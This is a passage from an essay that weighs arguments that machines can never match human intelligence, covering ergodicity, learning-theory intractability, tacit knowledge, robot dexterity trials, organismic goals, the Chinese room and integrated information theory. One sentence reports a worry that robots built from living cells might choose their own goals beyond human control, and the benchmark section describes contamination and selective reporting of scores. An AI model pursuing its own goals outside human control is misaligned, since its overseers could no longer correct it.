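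The left side is the long-run average of X along a single history, and E[X] is its average across all possible histories. If the left side doesn't converge, or converges to a value other than E[X], the process is non-ergodic. What happens in one history may then depend on where it started and on what has happened since.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so across many players wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

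Suppose four people start with £100 each, play two rounds and between them get every possible sequence of wins and losses. One ends with £225, two with £90 and one with £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 50 pence. The expected average is over £13,000 because a tiny number of players become extremely rich.

Machine-learning programs adjust themselves to reduce their average error on a set of examples. Statisticians can prove that good results on the examples will carry over to new cases, but only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as before. That proof would not cover a program trained on twenty years of eviction cases if parliament then suspended evictions because of an epidemic. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is always changing in this way.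 On their view, people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so no sample of past behaviour can ever be adequate.

Changes of this kind are a real problem for machine learning, but non-ergodicity alone doesn't make the problem insoluble. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program that had seen a few hundred rounds could estimate the two multipliers and their odds, and then predict both averages correctly. It would have to track the logarithm of a player's wealth, which goes up or down by fixed amounts with the same odds every round, so its changes are ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith accept that their simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the lack of patterns, and they would have to show that human affairs have too few of them, when law, language and illness seem to have many.

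Losing the statistical guarantee also doesn't mean that a program will fail. A human judge learned the law before the epidemic too, but she can read the new statute and apply it because she already knows how to read statutes. A program that had learned to read statutes might be able to do the same, and the only way to find out is to test it.

### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

People who think machines can match the brain sometimes appeal to a theorem about neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. With one input, this works because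 each unit can contribute a smooth step, two steps make a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve. If good judging is a function from case files to judgments, some network should closely approximate it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem gives no reason to think that training will ever find the right connection strengths. They are correct, and their whole argument depends on this distinction between whether the right program exists and whether it can be found. They also object that the theorem covers only a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas the world is open and shifting, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. These objections are weaker. Every case file is finite, so the files up to any given length form a bounded set. A judge who rules differently after a new statute can still be following one stable function,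 if the statute counts as part of the input.

They raise similar objections to Deutsch's principle, that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. They think modern physics doesn't support it, and that it wouldn't help anyway without the equations and starting conditions for a brain. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a human judge's brain also has only one history, and she can't predict her environment either. She does her job anyway, so an exact simulation of her that received the same evidence would do it too.

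### What test scores measure

Landgrebe and Smith also have to explain why AI systems do so well on standard tests, or benchmarks. They answer that the scores are a poor guide to general ability.

SWE-bench gives a model 2,294 real problems from open-source software projects and checks its solutions with the projects' own tests. The best systems were scoring nearly 80 per cent on a subset that people had validated. In February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would stop reporting results on this subset. It had audited 138 of the subset's problems, which a strong model could not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The problems and solutions were public, so they had probably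 entered the training data, a problem known as contamination.

Contamination inflates a model's score, while tests that reject working solutions lower it. The 59.4 per cent is a share of the problems that a model was failing, not of the whole benchmark.

A later test, SWE-bench Pro, uses private commercial code to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it when it came out in 2025, compared with more than 70 per cent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gap is partly because the new tasks are longer and harder.

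Researchers have found similar problems with other tests of AI models. In one experiment, they hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all conditions. When one model marks another's answers, it tends to favour long answers and ones with citations, whether or not they are correct. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This inflates scores through luck, even when the versions are equally good. If a company tests 20 such versions and each score has a random error of about ten points, the best score will typically be nearly 20 points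 too high.

Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. They don't claim that it proves their thesis, and they acknowledge that a bad test of an ability is no evidence that the ability is missing. But they predict that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training data. AI systems have already proved theorems that nobody had proved before, which is evidence against this prediction because those proofs can't have been in the training data.

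They also say that AI-written code has so many errors that it raises maintenance costs and causes outages. A footnote adds that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review their output. Sensible companies review human programmers' code as well.

### Does a machine have to predict a brain?

Rapaport (2024), a former colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, gives the most detailed reply to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He argues that "we cannot model complex systems" might mean either that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for doing it or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim, and give the halting problem as an example of such an impossibility. But Rapaport finds no proof in the book that modelling complex systems is impossible, only a long and detailed survey of current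 methods that fall short.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will invent new kinds of model. But they argue that modelling a mind would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that no such advance would ever come. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that nobody could have imagined calculus either before it was invented. He also suspects that their claim is close to true by definition, since their book describes complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict reliably. If so, it is an open question whether the brain, or the part of its activity that matters to thinking, is complex in this sense. One of the textbooks that Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

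In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law that rules out AGI. Their evidence supports the claim that AGI is infeasible now, and perhaps very hard to make feasible, but it does not prove that AGI is impossible.

The premise that an AGI must come from a predictive model of the brain is even more doubtful. Chess programs beat every human champion without predicting what happens in any champion's brain. Rapaport points out that human ability covers a range, and an AI only has to fall within that range, not reproduce a particular person. He makes the same point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith demand that these cars have the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can give, though there is no such proof for human drivers.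 A reasonable standard is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some of their accidents are of a new kind.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that small errors grow exponentially in a complex system, so an approximate model soon becomes useless. But acting well doesn't always require long-range prediction. When someone balances a broom on their palm, the slightest tilt grows exponentially unless they correct it. No one could predict the broom's position ten seconds ahead, but the person balancing it doesn't need to, because they can see which way it is leaning and move their hand. Engineering students build machines that do the same with a pole on a cart. A good deal of skilled work, including much of what a judge does in a hearing, also depends on responding to what is happening rather than predicting far ahead.

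Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. As materialists, they have to accept that a physical object does this. Evolution and its owner's experience shaped that object, and both lie in the past, so at least one physical system has learned from the past how to handle new situations. They can reply that a brain isn't running a mathematical model and that a computer can do nothing else, but they would then need to explain why a system has to be impossible to model in order to cope with a world that can't be modelled. Rapaport suspects that limited models may even be necessary, since a creature that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act, and people get by with very incomplete pictures of the world.

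According to Rapaport, the book states that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation as a whole. He allows that ChatGPT, which appeared a few months after the book, arguably responds this way, though he doesn't think it understands anything.

### A theorem about learning from people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They set out to prove mathematically that finding such a program by learning from human behaviour is intractable.

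A problem is tractable if the time and memory it needs grow only moderately with its size, for example as the square or the cube. If the time doubles with every extra bit, a 10-bit problem takes about 1,000 steps and a 100-bit problem takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years for the 100-bit problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has as many perfect samples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something that a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the smaller set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no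 longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation. The fraction is the probability of doing so by chance. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the fraction is 1 per cent, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε(n). Dr Ingenia's method can fail most of the time. Both its chance of success and the margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. This is an extremely low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that if she can't clear it, real engineers with messy data can't either.

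### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof depends on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true.

The two cases can be hard to tell apart because a short program can produce labels that look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program, much as a good cipher produces text that looks random to anyone without the key. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard, meaning roughly that a fast way to solve it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

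Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could solve the puzzle quickly too:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her the samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run her method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the most accurate one.
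4. If that program clearly beats coin-tossing, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least one of her method's many runs will almost certainly find a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, nothing she finds will either. So the procedure quickly gives the right answer to the puzzle with high probability. Since the puzzle is intractable, her method can't exist.

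Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until somebody tests it properly. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a quick way to model all the pieces and put them together would be a quick way to model the whole. They also expect present systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may well be true, but a system can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still rarely be wrong. About 10<sup>30</sup> situations can be described in 100 bits, so a program that made one mistake in a million would be wrong in about 10<sup>24</sup> of them.

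### Whose behaviour is it?

AI-by-Learning takes as given a way to sample from a distribution, and its formal definition doesn't require that distribution to come from people, so the proof can use a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle in place of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues therefore haven't proved what they announced. Their proof shows, given standard assumptions, that *some* distributions are too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them. Guerzhoy set out the objection at length in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

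Computer scientists are familiar with problems that are hard in general but solvable in particular cases. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly, but in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for labelling photographs. The "situations" would be photographs and the "behaviours" would be the labels people give them, and the same reasoning would show that no fast method can learn to label photographs even slightly better than chance. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was among its first five guesses about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

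Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition. In most proofs of this kind that wouldn't matter, because the definition of the harder problem includes the artificial cases. Here the definition includes them only because it leaves out what makes behaviour human. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is still hard to learn, and nobody has a definition precise enough for that.

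A defender could also argue from ciphers. People can carry out any program with pen and paper, if they have enough time, so human behaviour includes the output of every cipher. Someone who watches a clerk encode messages may never be able to work out the key. But another human clerk couldn't work it out either. A new clerk learns the job by being told the key, and a machine that is told the key only has to learn to follow instructions.

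### Inductive bias

The image network succeeded because it treated some rules for labelling pictures as more likely than others. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen the first seven labels. Of the 256 ways to label all eight, two fit what the learner has seen, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all 256 are equally likely, no learner can predict the last label better than a coin toss. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, generalise this by showing that every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible rules.

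A learner can do better only with an inductive bias, a tendency to choose some rules over others that fit the data just as well. If the seven labels are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, a learner biased towards simple patterns will predict 1 for the last. Image networks usually have a built-in bias towards treating a cat in the left half of a picture like one in the right half. These biases work because real pictures, unlike Perfect-vs-Chance puzzles, have regularities that match them.

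A preference for short programs wouldn't be enough on its own. In the hard puzzles, a short program does generate the labels, but nobody can find it quickly. For the theorem to apply to people, human behaviour would have to be like a cipher, with a simple rule underneath and no usable clues on the surface. But human behaviour seems to offer usable clues. People who hear half a sentence can often guess the next word, and children learn to talk from a few years of listening to those around them. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has given children's brains the right biases, and that engineers may never find equally good ones. That may be true, but their theorem gives no reason to expect engineers to fail.

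Guerzhoy also argues that a physicalist should be wary of this kind of theorem. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either the standard assumption that some quickly checkable problems have no quick solution is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumption. Even with a whole planet and billions of years, evolution could not have come close to completing an exponential search. To try every string of only 200 bits, it would have needed more organisms than the Earth has atoms.

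Guerzhoy's own objection to the theorem offers a less drastic way out of the dilemma. A problem can be intractable in its worst cases and still be manageable in the case that nature happened to face. Evolution also could have arrived at any intelligent animal, while Dr Ingenia has to reproduce a particular pattern of behaviour from samples.

Engineers who want a machine to match people at a task have some of the freedom evolution had, because the machine doesn't have to do the task the way people do. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games, and went on to beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Its moves often didn't look human. Judging has no scoring rule as clear as checkmate, so a program that learned to write judgments would probably have to rely much more on human examples. But it would only have to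 learn what makes a judgment good, not everything a judge might say or do.

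## The case that intelligence needs a body, a life or unspoken skill

People with good judgment often can't explain what makes a judgment good, which makes it harder to learn. An experienced judge may see within minutes which of forty exhibits will decide a case, without knowing how she saw it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on examples like this. He began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *AI can't have tacit knowledge* (Akileish R, 2026) quotes that line to support the view that AI can't replace people at work.

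Polanyi called knowledge that we can't put into words tacit. For example, we can pick out a friend's face among a thousand others without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, and Polanyi gave the rule they follow: for a given angle of tilt, the sharpness of the curve has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist who tilts by 5 degrees at 5 metres a second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed, the radius is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner to ride. But an engineer could use it to program a robot that rides a bicycle. So even when people can't state the rule behind a skill, there may still be one that a machine could follow.

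### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from 1965 onwards, argued that expert skill usually isn't rule-following, even unconsciously. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a learner driver whose instructor tells her to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. The rule works badly on a steep hill, so the instructor adds exceptions. An experienced driver doesn't rely on a longer list of rules, but changes gear when the car sounds and feels as it did on earlier occasions when changing gear was right. Rules also need interpreting. If a driver needed a second rule to tell her when the first applied, and a third for the second, she would never change gear, so at some point she has to respond without consulting a rule.

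Dreyfus also argued that people see what is relevant without searching for it. In one of his examples, betting on horses, a program can compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, but a race might also depend on whether a horse is allergic to the goldenrod near the track, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody could list every such fact, and a program with an enormous list would still have to work out which items mattered in a given race. Human gamblers have no such list, but they see that the quarrel matters when they hear about it.

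Dreyfus thought they could do this because they had a background of ordinary understanding, which people acquire by growing up with a human body in a human culture. A chair, for example, makes sense only to creatures whose knees bend as ours do, and only in societies where people sit on chairs. Hardly anyone learns this as a fact, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write out the whole background as a set of facts.

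Dreyfus's argument was a very good one against the AI programs of the time, which mostly stored knowledge as statements and reasoned from them by explicit rules. He did not present it as a proof about every possible machine. In *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, he wrote that it is "not in principle impossible" for people to communicate with computers in ordinary language, though he saw good reasons to doubt that anyone would achieve this with the techniques of the day. He took neural networks more seriously, but suspected that a network might need a humanlike brain structure, body and set of needs before it would generalise from examples as people do.

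### Denning and the failure of Cyc

The computer scientist Peter Denning has restated the argument for an age of neural networks, with less of Dreyfus's caution. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, blames Turing for the belief that intelligence can exist without a body. According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he thinks that five kinds of tacit knowledge elude machine learning:

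- common sense
- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings
- feelings and perceptions
- performance skills, such as playing the violin
- social and historical culture

Denning calls the obstacle the representation problem. A computer can process only data and instructions in a suitable physical form, and he argues that tacit knowledge resists being put into any such form. His evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in the 1980s to give computers common sense by writing it down. After 40 years Cyc had 25 million entries, but Denning says even these did not give expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning, enough common sense to be experts. He concludes that much of what experts know can't be written as propositions.

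Cyc is decent evidence for that conclusion, but the representation problem conflates two kinds of encoding. Cyc's staff had to encode knowledge as statements that people could write and read. A neural network encodes what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which may number in the billions and which nobody has to write or understand. If the physical premise is true, a violinist's skill is also physically encoded, largely in the connections of her nervous system. Denning expects neural networks to form their own tacit knowledge that people can't understand. If they can, a computer can contain knowledge that nobody can state, and he needs another reason to think it can't contain ours. He adds that a robot without a biological body couldn't grasp how a violinist feels while playing, but an audience could still judge how well the robot played.

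Learning from examples doesn't solve the problem of relevance, though. Communications of the ACM describes a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma that made mistakes when harmless moles had a surgeon's ink marks beside them. A likely explanation is that doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink and cancer often appeared together in the system's training photographs. A dermatologist knows without being told that ink isn't a symptom. More varied photographs would probably fix this fault, but they wouldn't guarantee that the system had learned to ignore everything else a dermatologist ignores.

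### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Engineers can build a body and then find out how much of the skill it gains by having it practise. Rousse and Scapini observe in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI has so far put less direct pressure on the embodied skills of craftspeople than on knowledge work done with computers. But robots now learn many movements that programmers used to specify by hand. Figure, a California maker of humanoid robots, said in January 2026 that one neural network had replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code in its Helix 02 system, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026). Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that the network learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments.

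In September 2026 Figure reported testing its next system, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed, and the toys and linen were also new to it. It had up to three minutes to fold each towel so that all four corners were within about an inch of one another. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished job, and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

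Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. Figure trained another version on the same examples of the three chores, but without first using Index, a huge collection of videos in which people record their everyday actions with phones and wearable cameras. That version succeeded about 9 per cent of the time. So most of the robot's success in unfamiliar houses depended on videos of people, and no one had to put the skill into words. A competent adult would still pass nearly all of these trials, and would fold a towel in far less than three minutes.

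*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence with people at folding T-shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms. The model had learned to fold laundry on smaller robots, but had no examples of anyone folding it with these arms. The ten expert operators had an average of 375 hours' practice at controlling robots remotely, and were also trying the task on these arms for the first time. The model did about as well as they did, with a success rate that The Decoder gives as 80 per cent. It also used a different technique from the one in which operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the bigger arms.

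But the operators were working through the robot's clumsy grippers, and would surely have done better with their own hands. The result shows that the model could control those arms about as well as a person new to them, which is well short of folding shirts as well as a person can by hand. It also suggests that some of the remaining gap comes from the grippers rather than the program.

Ai and colleagues ran into Polanyi's problem when they found that some of what makes a job successful, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, is hard to express in language. They therefore also gave the model pictures of what the next stage should look like. Spoken instruction helped with other tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a robot told simply to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when someone talked it through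 the steps, and the engineers then used those coaching sessions to train it to do the task alone. A new kitchen assistant learns in much the same way, though usually with less coaching.

Robots do better in workplaces where the job is narrow. One robot using an earlier Physical Intelligence model at a cleaning business worked without human help 92 per cent of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Fine work is much harder. The best model in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials with changes such as unfamiliar objects and different lighting. But it removed a screw cap in only 4 of 10 attempts, and no model in the comparison ever fully inserted a screw. In *HEIR* (November 2026), the best of three models succeeded in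 68 per cent of trials on 20 pick-and-place tasks.

Today's robots therefore do lack ordinary human dexterity. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics. But the same results count against the claim that machines can't acquire unspoken bodily skill, because they have already acquired some of it.

### Goals that come from being alive

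A robot's body doesn't grow, feed itself or heal, and some researchers think this matters more than dexterity. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) starts from the way a living thing maintains itself. A cell's enzymes help make its parts, including more enzymes, and if this stops, the cell dies. Things can therefore go well or badly for the cell itself. Roli and colleagues argue that this is how organisms come to have goals of their own, even without a nervous system, while a program has only the goals its designers gave it.

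An organism with goals can look for new ways to reach them. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli and colleagues build their argument on such cases:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. An engine block's merits as a paperweight don't imply that it will crack coconuts.
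3. An algorithm can only make deductions within a fixed set of categories, which its designers supplied openly or by implication.
4. So an algorithm can't discover a truly new use for something, though people, chimpanzees and crows can.

They compare a program to a box of Lego. The bricks fit together in endless ways, but only as their connections allow. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can ignore the connections, and then nobody can say in advance what that person might build.

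*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to relevance in general. Organisms live in what they call a large world, full of vague and ambiguous cues, while algorithms work in a small world where every problem is already well defined. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to decide what is relevant. If that decision were itself a formal problem, something would first have to decide what was relevant to that problem, without end. They conclude that an algorithm can never fully capture how organisms see what is relevant, and they reject the physical Church–Turing thesis.

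### What the coconut does and doesn't prove

Nobody can list every use of an engine block, but a program doesn't need such a list, just as Descartes's talking machine didn't need a list of every possible reply. It doesn't need a category called "cracking coconuts" either, if its categories are fine enough. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used receive camera images and issue movement commands 50 times a second. Anything such a robot could do with an engine block, including cracking a coconut on it, is a sequence of those commands.

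Roli and colleagues would reply that the robot could find the right sequence only by luck, since it has no way to tell that it is getting closer. That's correct for a robot that moves at random. But they also accept that a program could work out the answer if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A program could learn these general facts without ever encountering an engine block and a coconut together. It's hard to see how a person would come up with the idea without knowing something similar.

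The regress about relevance resembles Dreyfus's regress about rules and has a similar answer. People don't go on forever deciding what to consider, because evolution and experience have left them with brains that respond to some things and ignore others. A trained network also responds to some features of its input more than others, without first deciding which ones to consider. It may respond to the wrong features, as the melanoma system did, but that is a mistake rather than an infinite regress.

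The point about goals is stronger, at least for present systems. Roli and colleagues are right that designers choose the measure of success by which a learning program improves. For many jobs this hardly matters. A judge, for example, gets her cases from the parties, and the law determines what she has to decide. It matters more in science, where choosing a good question is a large part of the work. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) presents the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. But a machine that chose questions as fruitful as a scientist's would match the scientist at choosing them, even if it didn't care about the answers.

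Jaeger and colleagues allow that a program can mimic how organisms see what is relevant, though never completely. Roli and colleagues make a similar claim about the behaviour of organisms and compare it to Gödel's theorem. They point out that mathematicians still use number theory without trouble, because the truths it cannot prove rarely come up in practice. If the comparison holds, whatever an algorithm misses about organisms might rarely come up in a courtroom.

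Engineers might also try to give machines whatever organisms have. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* objects that equating mind with life rules out artificial minds just because they have the wrong biology, and mentions an alternative in which robotics would create agency directly in perception and movement. Computer simulations show small signs of such agency. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* searched grids of cells that change by fixed rules and found patterns that move around and react to obstacles while holding themselves together. These patterns are entirely algorithmic, but they are also very abstract and a long way from a bacterium.

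In the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) says that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents". The argument he makes with Roli and Kauffman is narrower, because it covers only algorithms that could run on a Turing machine, including those that control robots. They say an obvious way around this limit would be to build robots out of living cells. Such a robot would still be a machine in the broad sense, so some machine might match people even if their whole argument is right. They worry that it would choose its own goals and that people might not be able to control it.

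## Doing the task and having a mind

When people say that a machine will never do something, they often mean that it will never care or understand, not that its work will be bad. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that nobody could agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had done so. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

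A machine could fail Jefferson's test by writing bad sonnets, or by writing good ones and feeling nothing. Readers can recognise a bad sonnet, but they can't tell from a good one whether its author felt anything.

Turing quoted this passage in 1950 and replied that, if feelings are the only test, nobody can be sure that other people think either. In practice we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested an oral examination instead. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted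 that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as "an easy contrivance".

This would be a good test of whether the machine can explain and defend its poem, but not of whether it feels anything. Turing also thought that most people would drop Jefferson's objection rather than doubt that other people have minds. But they can consistently keep the objection and still believe that other people have minds. Other people have brains like mine, which gives me a reason to think they feel things, and that reason doesn't apply to a computer.

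Turing was more convincing when he said that claims that "no machine will ever do X" are often disguised forms of Jefferson's objection. His list of things machines supposedly can't do includes both abilities, such as learning from experience and using words properly, and experiences, such as enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that describing how a machine could do one of these things seldom impressed people, because they thought any mechanical method must be "rather base". Someone who says that no machine will ever write a good sonnet, then reads a good one by a machine and objects that the machine felt nothing, either has changed the subject or was talking about feelings all along.

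### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs lack minds is John Searle's, from 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by shape and passes out whatever characters the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it also only follows rules about shapes.

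The argument *assumes* that the room answers perfectly, so it can't show that a machine would answer badly.

Critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, work outdoors and still not understand it. His critics said that his head would then contain a second system that understood something he didn't. Intuition can't easily settle this, partly because the story leaves out how much work the rules would involve. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion simple calculations to produce each word or part of a word. A person doing one calculation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce each one. Searle could fairly say that more calculation doesn't add up to understanding, but few people can have reliable intuitions about a process that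 large.

Searle's biological naturalism holds that brains cause minds through their specific biology, much as stomachs cause digestion. He did not think the mind was a soul. He accepted that a machine can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers would think too. He denied only that running a program is enough for thinking, which is consistent with his concession that a simulated mathematician could do a mathematician's work.

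### Life and integrated information

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *AI and Consciousness* cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100.

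The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that computers are not conscious, whether or not consciousness requires life. The theory assumes that every experience has five features, such as being unified, and derives from them the conditions that a physical system must meet to be conscious. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures roughly how far the system's causes and effects form a whole that is more than its separate parts.

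Present computers score poorly on this measure. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that what each transistor does next depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so the computer breaks up into many small pieces, whatever software it runs. *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that digital computers would experience "next to nothing", even if they behaved like us or faithfully simulated a human brain. But according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), under the theory an artificial silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

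The theory also implies that consciousness isn't needed for any particular behaviour. For example, a device might light a lamp whenever someone has pressed its button an odd number of times. It can do this with a loop, using one switch that remembers its last position. For up to 100 presses, it can instead use a chain of 100 components, each passing its result only to the next. A system with no loops has a Φ of zero. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, a loop-free system can implement any input-output function, so an unconscious system could produce any behaviour that a conscious one does. The loop-free version may be enormous, so this may be possible only in principle. The theory is also hard to test, because two systems that give the same answers in every experiment can have completely different values of Φ.

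### Lerchner's mapmaker

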